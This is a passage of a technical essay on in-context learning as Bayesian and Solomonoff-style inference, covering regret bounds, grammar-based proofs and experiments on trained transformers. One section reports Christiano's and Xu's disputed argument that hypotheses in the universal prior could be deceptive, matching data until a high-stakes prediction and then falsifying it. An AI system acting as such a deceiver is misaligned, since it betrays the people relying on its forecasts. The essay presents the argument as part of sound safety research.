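Hahn and Goyal adapted the last step from the proof that Solomonoff induction succeeds on every computable source. (The printed proof inverts u and counts unordered sets of objects instead of ordered sequences, but both errors are easy to correct.) They add that if any program could serve as a derivation tree, D would become Kolmogorov complexity, the program length K in Solomonoff's bound, and their predictor would become the universal mixture.

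For example, let ρ = 3.0, R_n = 1, D(φ) = 2, a = 2, u = 1 and L = 500. Then C is about 30 nats, and the predictor's expected number of errors is at most about 44, however long the prompt. Over a thousand examples, that is an error rate of at most about 4.4%. The bound is useless for a prompt of ten examples, because it allows every answer to be wrong.

Whether the bound stays useful as prompts get longer depends on how fast R_n grows. If the number of repetitions follows a power law, with P(N = n) proportional to n⁻³, R_n grows like ln n. In the same illustration, the limit for a thousand examples rises from 44 errors to about 63. But if the list stops with probability 0.2 after each item, long lists are exponentially rare, and R_n grows in proportion to n. Each example then adds 0.22 nats, and the bound allows an error rate of 32% however long the prompt gets. A hidden Markov chain that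 leaves a list with a fixed probability at each step behaves this way. The actual error rate could still go to zero, because those 0.22 nats come from predicting that the list will continue, which the task doesn't require.

Hahn and Goyal conclude that if R_n grows more slowly than n, the error on the nth prompt must converge to zero. The theorem bounds a sum, so it shows only that the average error over lengths 1 to n goes to zero, and errors could still recur at increasingly rare lengths. Since the inputs must all differ, n can't exceed the number of objects, so the limit makes sense only for a series of ever larger worlds.

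A prompt that pairs France with Paris and Japan with Tokyo shows why the proof needs no separation between functions. "Capital" and "largest city" fit these examples equally well, so the predictor can weight them in any way without making a mistake until the prompt reaches a country where they differ, such as Australia. The predictor may then get the answer wrong, but the completed example is evidence against the function that gave the wrong answer, and the bound allows for such errors.

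The bound still holds when misleading rules are added to the grammar. Hahn and Goyal consider a rule that produces the same lists as the loop, except that the last answer is random. If list lengths follow a power law, the chance that the next answer is the random one is about 1/n after n examples, and the total log loss grows like ln n, in line with the upper bound. They use this to argue that a bound must depend on R_n, but the construction shows this only for log loss and not for wrong answers, because the right answer is still the most probable when all the wrong ones together have a probability of only about 1/n.

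Zhang and colleagues assume domination, whereas Hahn and Goyal prove it for a grammar with certain properties, with a constant that they can calculate. Their theorem fails for a language whose documents never repeat an operation across objects. They point out that Xie and colleagues' account relies on a similar assumption, since it explains the Einstein prompt only if texts about different people tend to follow one another within a document.

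### Why plain context-free grammars fail

In a context-free grammar, the expansion of one branch of the tree can't depend on the expansion of another. Suppose that φ returns the same string w of 20 random letters for every input. A prompt with n examples is then x₁ w x₂ w … xₙ w, with separators. Predicting the next w requires copying the earlier ones, but a context-free grammar can't force two arbitrarily long strings to match, because the language of all strings of the form ww is not context-free (a classical result). The grammar has to generate each w afresh, so the description length of the prompt grows with n times the length of w.

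The same R_n must hold for every operation. If an operation's tree has D nodes, n separate copies need about nD nodes, which is (n − 1)D more than a single copy. For every n above 1, this difference grows without limit as D grows, so R_n is infinite.

A context-free grammar can still include a special rule for one function, such as a rule that repeatedly writes a country, its capital and a separator. In-context learning would then work for capitals, but a finite set of special rules can't cover every function that can be described by combining others. The same limit applies to a fixed list of hidden Markov models, which are less expressive than context-free grammars. Adding other rules that produce the same format can also stop the predictor from learning even the function that has its own rule. In a grammar with general loops, adding such rules changes only the constants.

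Hahn and Goyal tested the role of loops by training small transformers on documents from a simple grammar of this kind. Removing either loops or the construct that introduces a new object related to an earlier one made in-context learning impossible, while removing if-then-else rules did no noticeable harm. The tasks became harder with more functions but not with more objects, as the theorem predicts. Transformers trained on a mixture of five hidden Markov models, designed like Xie and colleagues' dataset, couldn't solve the tasks.

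### A fixed mixture and a universal mixture on the same prompt

Solomonoff's universal mixture doesn't need a grammar with loops, because its hypotheses include every program. One such program draws independent examples from θ*, starting from the prompt's start distribution, and joins them with delimiters. If θ* and the start distribution are computable, so is this process, even though no single document concept would generate such text. The universal mixture therefore dominates it. If its shortest program has 200 bits, the total regret is at most 200 ln 2, or about 139 nats, for a prompt of any length (ignoring the constant of proportionality in the weights, as before).

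For comparison, suppose a fixed mixture contains five equally probable hidden Markov models, one of which is θ*. Suppose also that the examples have the same distribution as the openings of θ*'s documents, and that θ* loses 3 nats of log-probability per example at the joins. Keeping only the term for θ* bounds the regret above by ln 5 + 3n, or about 1.6 + 3n, nats. This bound is smaller than 139 nats for prompts of up to 45 examples and larger for longer prompts.

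Both figures are upper bounds, so their crossing at 46 examples doesn't prove that the universal mixture predicts better from that point on. The fixed mixture may contain another concept that fits the format better than θ* does. In some cases, the earlier lower bound for a fixed mixture shows which mixture predicts better. That bound is 1.61 nats per example if no concept gives the delimiter a probability above 0.2, as in the biography example.

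| Examples in the prompt | Universal mixture: at most | Five concepts: at least | Five concepts: at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 139 nats | 16 | 32 |
| 46 | 139 | 74 | 140 |
| 100 | 139 | 161 | 302 |
| 1,000 | 139 | 1,609 | 3,002 |

The lower bound exceeds 139 nats from 87 examples on, so the universal mixture is certain to have less total regret from that point.

This advantage concerns the whole text of the prompt, including its delimiters. For the answers alone, the universal mixture is still guaranteed to make at most 200 errors in expectation if the answers are deterministic. The fixed mixture's bound of 1.6 + 3n gives no useful limit, because it allows more than one error per example. The fixed mixture's answers may be perfect, or they may get steadily worse, as they did in the biography example.

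Neither bound guarantees much for the short prompts that people usually write. With five examples, the bound for the universal mixture is 28 nats per example. Adding the right hypotheses to the fixed mixture would help more. If it gave equal weight to 20 million processes, one for each combination of a million tasks and 20 formats, its total regret on any of them would be at most 16.8 nats. Many of these processes would be nearly the same, but that would not weaken the bound.

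### Trained networks are computable

No computer can run Solomonoff's method exactly, so its guarantee can apply to a language model only through an approximation. Neth argues that no computable approximation keeps the long-run behaviour that makes the method attractive. He relies on a construction that Hilary Putnam published in 1963, which uses any computable predictor of bits to build an infinite sequence. Each bit in the sequence is 0 if the predictor gives a probability of at least ½ that it will be 1, and 1 otherwise.

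The resulting sequence is computable because the predictor is. The predictor never gives the next bit a probability above ½, so its log loss is at least 0.69 nats per bit, which is no better than guessing. For example, a predictor that always answers ½ fails on the sequence of all zeros, although a very short program prints that sequence. Solomonoff's mixture would eventually predict any such sequence almost perfectly.

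Neth presents this as a dilemma for defenders of Solomonoff's method. They answer the worry about the choice of universal machine with convergence, and the worry about computability with approximations. But two approximations can fail on different sequences, in which case neither need be absolutely continuous with respect to the other, and they may disagree forever. Defenders must therefore give up either computability or the guarantee that the effects of their arbitrary choices will eventually disappear.

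One reply is that the approximations are only tools for reporting the probabilities of an agent whose real prior is Solomonoff's. Neth doubts that a physical agent could have an uncomputable prior, because it can represent and act on only computable priors.

I think Putnam's argument refutes any claim that a network is a universal predictor but matters less for prompts. His sequence for a particular network has a description about as long as the network's own. For a network with a billion weights of 16 bits each, that is up to 16 billion bits, and Solomonoff's mixture is guaranteed to beat the network on this sequence only after about that many bits of it. The network may also fail on simpler sequences, but we can't tell which ones from the construction. A guarantee for in-context learning also doesn't need to cover every computable process. The mixture of 20 million prompt processes is computable,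 and its regret on each of them is bounded.

### Language models as approximate Solomonoff inductors

Several papers nevertheless use Solomonoff's method as a model of what language models do. Young and Witbrock (2024), in *Transformers As Approximations of Solomonoff Induction*, hypothesize that transformers approximate it better than any other existing method of sequence prediction, and discuss evidence for and against this. The hypothesis only compares transformers with other existing methods, so it could be true even if the approximation were poor.

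*Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction* (2025) makes a stronger claim in its title, and points to computable approximations that converge to the universal mixture. These approximations rise steadily towards the probability of a string. But a prediction is the ratio of two such probabilities, and Neth notes that no algorithm can approximate that ratio steadily from below. Estimates of the ratio eventually converge, but they can move away from the right value before they do. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) rejects the comparison with Solomonoff induction altogether.

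*Learning Universal Predictors* (2024) builds such an approximation by training networks on the output of randomly generated programs for a universal machine, a procedure that would converge to Solomonoff induction in the limit. Larger networks did better, and large transformers trained on this data transferred what they had learned to other tasks. On Markov sources of varying order, large transformers and LSTMs (an older kind of network that reads a sequence one step at a time) reached optimal performance. These sources have an exact Bayesian solution, so the result shows that networks can match a particular mixture, but not that they match the universal one.

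Elmoznino and colleagues show that a learner's total next-token loss on a dataset, in bits, plus the length of a description of the learner, is at least the dataset's Kolmogorov complexity. Every compression method, good or bad, satisfies this lower bound, so it does not guarantee that ordinary training produces a good predictor. Solomonoff's bound also limits the loss from above, by the complexity of the source plus the unavoidable randomness in the data. The training objective does not ensure such an upper limit on tasks unlike those in training, and Elmoznino and colleagues found that current in-context learners can underfit and can fail on new tasks.

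*Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (2026) examines how far the ideal predictor's guarantees hold for a network that only approximates it because of limited capacity, imperfect training and finite data. In one easy case, if the network's log loss on the prompts themselves is within 0.001 nats per token of the ideal mixture's, the approximation adds at most 2 nats to the regret over a 2,000-token prompt.

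Training, however, measures the network's error only on sequences from the training mixture. If a prompt process has a weight of 2⁻²⁰⁰ in that mixture, its sequences make up about one in 10⁶⁰ of the training data, unless other hypotheses also produce them. For the exact mixture, this rarity adds at most its logarithm, 139 nats, to the total log loss on a prompt. For a trained network, guarantees like the theorem of Zhang and colleagues multiply the average error by κ, which could be as large as 10⁶⁰. A low average training loss would then not guarantee a low error on such prompts.

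Another of Hahn and Goyal's experiments suggests that networks can do much better than this worst case. They deleted every training document that contained a string in the format of a test prompt with at least four examples (fewer than 0.02% of the documents) and trained a new model on the rest. Its accuracies on the test tasks correlated highly with those of a model trained on all the documents. A predictor that had fitted the remaining documents exactly would have given such prompts a probability of zero, so the network's success came from how it generalised beyond its training distribution, which none of these bounds describes.

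## What hypotheses that cannot be told apart can still change

Hypotheses that give the same probability to everything observed so far are harmless when forecasting more data from the same source. They can look harmless in general, because the regret bound holds whether or not the data ever separate them.

*Convergent Emergence of In-Context Learning Across Modalities* (2026) calculates how often the examples leave the test answer undetermined when the test input comes from the same source as the examples. A function is drawn at random from a finite family, and n example inputs and a test input are then drawn at random. A rival function leaves the answer undetermined only if it agrees with the true one on all n examples and disagrees on the test input. If the two functions disagree on a share d of the inputs, this happens with probability of about d(1 − d)ⁿ. The probability is small when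 d is large, because the examples usually rule the rival out, and also when d is small, because the functions are unlikely to disagree on the test input. With eight examples, it is at most 0.043 for any one rival. In the paper's set-up, even after adding up the risk from all rivals, eight examples determine the test answer with probability above 0.99.

This calculation doesn't cover a test input that someone chose because it was unusual. Hypotheses that agree on all the usual inputs can give different answers on such an input, and the earlier examples provide no evidence about which is right.

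### Prompts that training text almost never contains

Xie and colleagues assume that the language model fits the mixture p exactly. Reizinger and colleagues show that an almost exact fit isn't enough. According to their Proposition 3.1, for every ε > 0 there is a length n₁ such that, for every n ≥ n₁, some distribution q_n satisfies

KL(p‖q_n) ≤ ε

and still prefers a wrong answer after a prompt with n examples.

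The distribution q_n has the same next-token probabilities as p, except those for the answer that follows n examples and a test input. There, q_n assigns the runner-up the average of p's probabilities for the best answer and the runner-up, plus a tiny amount δ/2. It assigns the best answer the same average minus δ/2, so the runner-up becomes the model's answer.

The change affects only documents that begin with n examples in the format of a prompt. Under p, such documents have a total probability of at most c₂ⁿ, where c₂ is the bound on delimiter transitions from Assumption 2. The change costs at most ln(2/(1 − δ)) nats in each of them, so

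KL(p‖q_n) ≤ c₂ⁿ ln(2/(1 − δ)).

For example, suppose that no concept gives the delimiter a probability above 0.2 at the end of an example. Then at most one document in 9.8 million starts with ten examples in the right format. Suppose also that after such a prompt p gives "Polish" 0.6 and "French" 0.3, while the altered model gives them 0.449 and 0.451. The change raises the expected log loss by 0.052 nats on these prompts, or by about 5 × 10⁻⁹ nats per document on average. An expected five nats of evidence between the two models would therefore take about a billion documents. Yet the altered model's top answer on these prompts is "French", which is wrong 70% of the time, while p's is "Polish", which is wrong 40% of the time. With twenty examples, five nats of evidence would take about 10¹⁶ documents.

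Each q_n fails at only one prompt length and otherwise gives the same answers as p. To get a single model that fails on all long prompts, we can make the same change at every length from n₁ on. The bounds on the effects of these changes form a geometric series, so the total effect is at most 1/(1 − c₂) times the bound for n₁. In the example, the bound for altering the answers after ten or more examples is only 25% larger than the bound for ten examples alone.

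The printed proof has two gaps. It counts only one delimiter state, and it leaves out θ* because a single point in a continuous family has zero prior probability. If θ* has positive prior probability, the bound needs an extra term, which also shrinks exponentially because a delimiter is never certain under θ*.

The proposition shows that the conclusion of Xie and colleagues' theorem can fail on long prompts for any positive error in the fit. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which assumes an exact fit. The proposition also doesn't show that ordinary training would ever produce a model like q_n. Reizinger and colleagues point out that even small transformers learn in context when their test loss is only close to the minimum. They attribute this to inductive biases, the tendencies of an architecture and a training method to favour some models over others that fit equally well.

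### Equal loss, different continuations

When a prompt has probability zero in the training distribution, even an exact fit to that distribution doesn't determine how a model will continue the prompt. Reizinger and colleagues tested this with a small transformer and an artificial language in which every text consists of some number of a's followed by the same number of b's. The texts therefore obey two rules: the numbers of a's and b's are equal, and no a comes after a b.

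Of the 256 possible strings of eight letters, only five can begin such a text. Any continuation of the other 251 breaks at least one rule, but it can still make the numbers of a's and b's equal. For example, adding two b's to "abaa" gives "abaabb", which has three of each letter even though two a's wrongly follow a b. Reizinger and colleagues measured how often the model's continuations of such eight-letter prompts obeyed the equal-numbers rule.

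They also trained two altered versions of the model on additional data made up of impossible prompts with continuations. In one version the continuations always left one extra letter of one kind, and in the other they always made the letter counts equal.

| Training | Validation loss | Continuations with equal numbers | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.0215 | 43.7% | 34–63% |
| With unequal continuations | 0.0223 | 0% | 0% |
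| With equal continuations | 0.0199 | 83% | 63–100% |

The 43.7% figure is an average over 20 runs with different random seeds, and the rate before training was zero. The losses are only approximately equal, and the model that followed the rule most often also had the lowest loss. But impossible prompts never occur in the validation text, so the loss can't measure how a model continues them.

The range of 34% to 63% across ordinary runs is better evidence of how much ordinary training leaves to chance. The rates of 0% and 83% don't show this, because the altered models had extra data on exactly these prompts.

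Mészáros, Ujváry and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Extrapolation in Language Models*, extended the experiment to six artificial languages and five architectures. Transformers did best on the more complex languages but poorly on the two simplest. In one of the two simplest, each text starts with b and contains an even number of a's, and the impossible prompts start with a. After these prompts, LSTMs made the number of a's even in 86% of their continuations, Mamba (a more recent architecture that also reads text step by step) in 59% and transformers in 45%, although the test losses were all between 0.274 and 0.277. The architectures also differed on possible prompts, where LSTMs followed the rule 93% of the time, Mamba 63% and transformers 39%.

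Mészáros and colleagues propose that a rational model should handle prompts that the training data leave open by extending the simplest theories consistent with those data. They formalise this with a prior modelled on Solomonoff's, which can't be computed. Such a prior also depends on the choice of universal machine. If two theories differ only on impossible prompts, more training text can't reduce the effect of that choice.

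Two networks can agree on every prompt and still respond differently to further training, because different weights can produce the same function and further training starts from the weights. Reizinger and colleagues cite an experiment that embedded a small transformer in a larger one without changing its function. Training the larger network moved it from the embedded solution to another with the same pretraining loss, and the two solutions differed by 10% in accuracy after fine-tuning.

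### Hypotheses that differ only later

Hypotheses can also agree on everything observed so far but differ on a later observation. In the earlier example of two concepts that both produce heads for a million tosses, the odds stay at the prior odds throughout those tosses, and all the regret occurs on the next one. If the true concept had a prior weight of 0.001, that regret would be 6.9 nats, or only 0.000007 nats per toss when averaged over the million.

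Log loss counts all tokens equally, but the decisions that depend on them may not be equally important. The regret bound limits how many errors someone makes by acting on the more probable forecast, but not how much each error costs. Suppose a dam operator relies on a daily forecast of whether the reservoir will overflow. Opening the gates in time costs £1,000 and a flood costs £10 million. Under hypothesis H, the reservoir never overflows, and under H′, it overflows on day 5,001. If H′ is true and has a prior probability of 0.001, an operator who always acts on the more probable forecast makes one error in 5,001 days, and it costs £10 million.

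An operator who compares expected costs does better. On day 5,001, leaving the gates closed has an expected cost of 0.001 × £10 million = £10,000, so opening them is worthwhile. The operator doesn't need to know which hypothesis is true, but opening the gates is worthwhile only if the prior probability of H′ is above 0.0001. The 5,000 days of data don't help to set that prior, because both hypotheses predicted them equally well.

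When a pattern could break at many different points, the data rule out the early ones. Suppose a pattern has probability ½ of lasting forever and probability ½ × 1/(j(j + 1)) of breaking at observation j. After m observations without a break, the probability that the next one breaks the pattern is 1/(m + 2)², and the probability that the pattern ever breaks is 1/(m + 2). After a thousand observations, these probabilities are about one in a million and one in a thousand.

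Solomonoff's universal mixture includes every computable hypothesis of this kind. Paul Christiano argued in a 2016 blog post that some of them might make predictions that are deliberately false, and Mark Xu's *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (2020) expands on the argument. Some short programs simulate universes in which intelligent beings could evolve. These beings might realise that someone elsewhere uses the universal mixture to make decisions, and arrange for their universe's output to match the data that person sees. They would do this until an important decision depended on the next prediction, then falsify that prediction. Christiano thinks such programs could have more weight in the mixture than a direct description of the data, because a direct description of a camera's readings, for example, needs many bits to specify where the camera is.

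The regret bound partly addresses this concern, because each false prediction reduces the imitations' weight relative to the true process, which limits the total log loss they can cause. But the beings would choose when to cause that loss. *Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them* considers people who use the universal prior for one important prediction, where a single error could be enough.

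The argument remains disputed. One objection is that the beings couldn't control the predictions because they couldn't observe which part of their universe the program outputs. In *Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument* (2025), Cole Wyeth describes a different doubt. He used to think that if the universal mixture gives such interference significant weight, we should too, so expecting it would be a correct belief rather than the result of an attack. He has since partly changed his mind.

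### Actions that nobody takes

In the cases discussed so far, the forecasts don't affect which data arrive. An agent that chooses actions also chooses what it will observe, so it may never get the data that would separate two hypotheses.

A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and its value is the expected future reward from following it, with later rewards usually counting for less. Leike distinguishes on-policy learning, where an agent learns the value of the policy it follows, from off-policy learning, where it learns the value of a different policy, usually the best one.

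Leike proves that if a Bayesian mixture includes the true environment, its estimate of the value of the agent's own policy converges to the true value with probability 1. This follows from strong merging, which means that the mixture's forecasts of everything the agent will observe under that policy become accurate. The result doesn't extend to actions the agent doesn't take.

Suppose an agent can choose a safe action with a reward of 0.5 or a risky one whose reward is always 1 in a "good" environment and always 0 in a "bad" one. The agent gives the good environment a prior probability of 0.4 and considers only the next reward. It chooses the safe action because the risky one has an expected reward of 0.4. The safe action gives the same reward in both environments, so the agent learns nothing about which one it is in and makes the same choice in every later round. It predicts its own rewards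 perfectly from the start, but if the environment is good, it receives 0.5 less in every round than it would from the risky action.

An agent that cares about later rewards has a reason to experiment. Let γ be the value of a reward one round later relative to the same reward now. Trying the risky action once and then choosing the better action is worth it if

0.4 + 0.3γ > 0.5,

which holds for γ above ⅓. But suppose that in the bad environment a single risky action reduces all future rewards to zero. The comparison is then 0.4 against 0.5 for any γ, and the agent never experiments. Leike's "dogmatic prior" works in a similar way. It locks a Bayesian agent into a bad policy for as long as that policy yields some reward.

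An agent can instead choose actions for the information they provide, which, according to Leike, can let it learn the values of actions outside its current policy. But measuring information by expected surprise can fail when a mixture's probabilities add up to less than 1, as Solomonoff's do. In one of Leike's examples, two environments are equally probable. Action α yields an observation that reveals the true environment with probability 0.1, and otherwise yields nothing. Action β yields an observation with probability 0.5, but it is the same observation in both environments. An agent that maximises the expected surprise of its observations values α at 0.43 bits and β at 0.5 bits, so it chooses β and learns nothing about which environment is true. An agent that maximises the expected change in its beliefs values α at 0.1 bits and β at zero, so it chooses α.

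Another method, Thompson sampling, draws an environment from the posterior, acts for a while as if it were the true one, and then draws again. In the original example with the safe and risky actions, each draw leads to the risky action with probability 0.4 until the agent finds out which environment it is in. Leike proves that the value of Thompson sampling converges to the best value still attainable. This guarantee is limited, because an agent that has permanently lost all future rewards satisfies it trivially.

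Passive data may not show what an action does, even when the action is common in the data. Suppose half the patients in a set of medical records chose to take a drug, and 80% of them recovered, compared with 40% of the others. The drug may have caused the difference, or it may have no effect and patients who were likely to recover anyway may have been more likely to take it. Both hypotheses can give every record the same probability, so more records of the same kind can't distinguish them. But if a doctor gave the drug to every patient, the recovery rate would be 80% if the drug caused the difference and 60% if it has no effect.

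### Forecasts, choices and explanations

Someone forecasting more of these medical records can ignore the difference between the two hypotheses. The doctor can ignore it too if the drug is free and harmless, because giving it to everyone is then reasonable under either hypothesis. If the drug has serious side effects, the right choice depends on whether it works, and the doctor needs different data, such as a trial that assigns the drug at random. In general, choosing an action requires telling the remaining hypotheses apart only when the best action differs between them, and even then, weighing the expected harms and benefits can sometimes settle the choice.

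If two concepts give the same answer to a prompt, a user who wants that answer doesn't need to know which concept is right. If they give different answers to an unusual prompt, the user needs evidence or a prior that favours the right answer to that prompt, but doesn't need to identify every feature of the true concept θ*.

The explanation "The model answered 'Polish' because it inferred the biography concept" is a claim about which concept the model used. Accurate answers can't establish this claim, because different lists of concepts can produce the same mixture. Showing which list, if any, describes the model's computation would take evidence from inside the model or an additional requirement that rules out the other lists.

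## What trained models show

Most experiments on in-context learning measure only how well a model predicts. Testing whether the posterior concentrates requires an estimate of the posterior or evidence from inside the network.

### Five synthetic concepts

In 2021 Xie and colleagues tested their theory on a synthetic dataset called GINC. They generated 1,000 documents, about 10 million tokens, from five hidden Markov concepts with equal prior probabilities. They trained small transformers and LSTMs on these documents, then prompted the models with 0 to 64 examples of 3, 5, 8 or 10 tokens each. The correct answer was always the most probable one under θ*, so someone who knew θ* and how the examples start would score 100%.

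Accuracy rose with the number of examples and with their length, for both kinds of network. In-context learning failed in a four-layer transformer under each of three changes:

- When all training documents came from one concept, extra examples didn't help. A model of such documents has no concept to infer.
- When the training data had random transitions, the model saw every possible pair of neighbouring tokens but still didn't learn in context.
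- When the prompts came from five new concepts, accuracy stayed low. The mixture has no correct term for such prompts.

These results all fit the view that the networks infer a concept from the prompt. They don't show how much weight the networks put on the correct concept, because Xie and colleagues measured only accuracy.

They also found that networks with similar losses on ordinary documents can differ in how well they learn in context. These results are for a vocabulary of 50 tokens and prompts with 64 examples of ten tokens:

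| Network | Validation loss | Accuracy, with 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer, 4 layers | 1.50 | 60.2 ± 5.7% |
| Transformer, 12 layers | 1.33 | 81.2 ± 7.1% |
| Transformer, 16 layers | 1.33 | 84.7 ± 3.4% |
| LSTM | 1.35 | 95.8 ± 1.1% |

Xie and colleagues take the rise from 81% to 85% as a sign that larger models learn better in context even when their loss is the same. The two intervals overlap, though, and with a vocabulary of 150 tokens the 12-layer model scored 98.4% and the 16-layer model 98.1%. The LSTM is better evidence that lower loss doesn't always mean better in-context learning. It had a slightly higher loss than the larger transformers but was at least 11 points more accurate, so the prompts contained information that the transformers didn't use.

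Accuracy also depended on the order of the examples. Xie and colleagues put ten sets of four examples into all 24 possible orders, and the four-layer transformer's accuracy differed by 10% to 40% between orders of the same set. Some dependence on order is compatible with exact Bayesian inference here, because the mixture models the prompt as one continuous document. Measuring how much of the variation is error would require comparing the transformer's predictions with the exact posterior predictive.

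### Does GINC satisfy Condition 1?

Xie and colleagues gave no value for either side of Condition 1, but their recipe for the dataset is detailed enough for an estimate.

Each hidden state pairs one of 10 entities with one of 10 properties. With 100 states, ε_start is at least ln 100, or 4.6 nats. One property emits the delimiter, so there are ten delimiter states, one per entity. The entity stays the same with probability at least 0.9, so the other nine share at most 0.1, and at least one of them has a probability of at most 0.011. The probabilities of moving to the delimiter property from each of the ten properties add up to 1, so the smallest is at most 0.1 and the largest is at least 0.1. The least probable move into a delimiter state under θ* therefore has a probability of at most 0.011 × 0.1 = 0.0011, while the most probable such move under any rival has a probability of at least 0.9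 × 0.1 = 0.09. The ratio c₂/c₁ is at least 81, so ε_delim is at least 2 ln 81 = 8.8 nats, and the whole threshold is at least 13.4 nats per example.

The examples provide much less evidence than that. If we draw two concepts by the published recipe, each step from one property to the next separates them by about 0.6 nats on average. The first token adds at most about 2.5 nats. A ten-token example has nine steps, so the total is about 8 nats at most. GINC therefore almost certainly fails Condition 1 at every length Xie and colleagues tested, but in-context learning still worked.

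The threshold in Condition 1 assumes the worst possible transition at every join between examples, but GINC's five concepts share the same probabilities for changes of entity, so those changes cancel out when the concepts are compared. The experiment supports the mixture account, but it can't show that in-context learning begins at this threshold.

### Random and biased labels

*Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (2022) reported that replacing the labels in a prompt with random ones barely reduced accuracy on a range of classification and multiple-choice tasks. The set of possible labels, the kind of input text and the overall format mattered more. Replacing the labels with random English words, which hid the possible labels from the model, still worked better than leaving labels out.

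The mixture account can explain this. If reviews followed by "positive" or "negative" are enough to identify sentiment classification, the model doesn't need correct labels. As with GINC, though, the experiment measured only accuracy.

Later experiments showed that labels do matter. Lin and Lee (2024), in *Dual Operating Modes of In-Context Learning*, describe a 2023 study by Pan and co-authors that compared several kinds of labels. Accuracy didn't improve with larger models or more examples when the labels were random, but it improved with both when the labels were correct and written as "0" and "1". Models can thus learn from the pairing of inputs and labels even when the label words don't reveal the task. Mao and colleagues warn that researchers have tested labels in different experimental settings, which may explain some of the conflicting conclusions.

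Lin and Lee argue that earlier experiments used too few examples to detect the harm wrong labels can do. They predicted that prompts with biased labels would work with few examples, by helping the model find a familiar task, but that errors would increase with more examples as the model began to fit the labels themselves. They found this pattern in Mistral 7B, Mixtral 8×7B, Llama 2 and GPT-4 when they used longer prompts.

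Prompt length can change the result. Suppose the prior again favours ordinary sentiment over inverted sentiment by 10,000 to 1, but only 60% of the labels in the prompt are wrong. Each example then adds an average of 0.2 ln 19, or 0.59 nats, to the log odds of the inverted concept, so overcoming the prior takes about 16 examples. Labels would therefore seem to hardly matter in an experiment with four examples per prompt, but to decide the answer in one with forty.

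The flipped-label theorem of Wies and co-authors doesn't cover rival concepts that differ from θ* only in their labels, such as the inverted concept. The decline that Lin and Lee observed suggests that real models also have such concepts available, and that the theorem's conditions don't hold for them.

### Finding the wrong task first

Lin and Lee derived their prediction from a model whose exact posterior has a formula. Each task is a linear regression with its own coefficients and average input. The tasks form several groups, and within each group the coefficients and average inputs follow a normal distribution around a centre. Examples shift the posterior's weight between groups and move the estimate within each group. Under mild assumptions, the group weights change most when there are few examples, and the estimates within groups matter more when there are many.

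This can make the first few examples harmful. Suppose one group has slopes near 1 and inputs centred on 1, while the other has slopes near −1 and inputs centred on −1. Within each group, the inputs have a variance of 1 and the slopes have a standard deviation of 0.2. The label noise has a standard deviation of 2. If the prompt comes from an unusual task with a slope of 1 and inputs at −1, each input favours the wrong group by 2 nats, while each label favours the right slope by at most 0.5 nats.

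If the two groups start out equally probable and we leave out the random noise in the labels, the squared error of the exact Bayesian prediction is 3.1 with no examples and 3.8 with two. It then falls to 1.0 after 100 examples and 0.03 after 1,000, as the estimated slope within the wrong group moves from −1 towards 1.

Lin and Lee call this rise and fall "early ascent" and offer it as a plausible explanation for why a language model sometimes does worse with a few examples than with none. Xie and colleagues had suggested that the distracting format of the prompt caused the drop they saw in GINC. If format is the cause, a more natural delimiter should remove the drop, whereas if the inputs point to the wrong task, the drop should remain until the inputs change.

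### A finite list of tasks that the network doesn't use

A network can also fail to use concepts that are easy to tell apart. Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, trained transformers on linear regression with a fixed list of M tasks. Each task was a vector w of eight random coefficients. Each sequence contained up to 16 examples of one task, with labels equal to w·x plus noise of variance 0.25.

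They compared the network with two exact Bayesian predictors. One averages over the M tasks in the list, weighted by their posterior probabilities, and gives the lowest possible loss on the training tasks. The other is ridge regression, the Bayesian predictor for a normal prior over all coefficient vectors, which gives the lowest possible loss on new tasks.

When trained on up to about 64 tasks, the network matched the predictor that uses the list of training tasks, and it did badly on new tasks. With more tasks its predictions moved towards those of ridge regression, and above a threshold between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks, extra training on the same list moved them closer still. Above that threshold, the network solved new tasks almost optimally, although its loss on the training tasks was higher than it could have been. "Non-Bayesian" in the paper's title therefore means non-Bayesian relative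 to the actual list of training tasks.

A lack of evidence can't explain why the network stopped using the list, because an exact Bayesian with the list would usually identify the task within one prompt. Two tasks w and w′ differ by 2‖w − w′‖² nats per example, which averages 32 nats for a random pair. In a list of 32,768 tasks, a typical task still differs from its nearest neighbor by roughly 1.8 nats per example, or about 29 nats over 16 examples. Prompts and training sequences also come from the same process, so no mismatch between them makes the task harder to identify.

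Limited memory for the exact coefficients doesn't fully explain it either. Raventós and colleagues replaced each task on the list with a narrow normal distribution centred on it, and chose the width that worked best on new tasks. The network still did better than this predictor. They suggest that some implicit regularisation in training favours the more general solution. Stronger weight decay, a penalty on large weights, lowered the threshold, while making a small network larger raised it.

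Three years later, Cagnetta and Christensen observed a similar competition in their model of documents with D topics. The alternative to knowing the topics is a simple rule that adds one to the count of each of the K tokens in the vocabulary:

p(next token is a) = (count of a + 1)/(t + K), after t tokens.

The flat-prior rule for coins extends to K outcomes, and the extended rule works equally well for known and new topics. With 512 topics and 32 tokens, a one-layer transformer first approached this rule on both kinds of topic. With more training documents, its loss on the known topics fell to that of the exact posterior over those topics, while its loss on new topics rose.

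The loss at each position in a document gives better evidence about concentration than an overall average. For a predictor that knows the list of topics, the excess loss from not knowing which topic applies falls exponentially once the document is long enough to identify it. For the add-one rule, the excess falls only as (K − 1)/(2t), where K is the vocabulary size and t is the number of tokens seen, and is still about 0.12 nats after 128 tokens when K is 32. With 32 topics and 64 tokens, the trained network's loss followed the exponential pattern on known topics but was worse than a uniform guess on new ones. With 8,192 topics, the network's best checkpoint followed the add-one rule on both known and new topics.

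With enough documents, a sufficiently capable network should learn even this longer list. But the scale found for topics, at which training tokens outnumber parameters, doesn't carry over to the regression experiment. With 32,768 tasks, the list contained 262,144 coefficients. In the main runs, Raventós and colleagues trained on about 2 billion labelled examples, nearly 8,000 per coefficient. The predictor for topics needs only token counts, which may make the list of topics easier to learn.

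Like Dalal, Misra and Parekh's experiments with rotations, these results show that networks can learn to weight hypotheses correctly in controlled problems, but strong evidence in the prompt doesn't ensure that they do. The number of training tasks, the amount of training and how the problem is written can matter more than the KL divergence between the hypotheses.

### A test based on continuations

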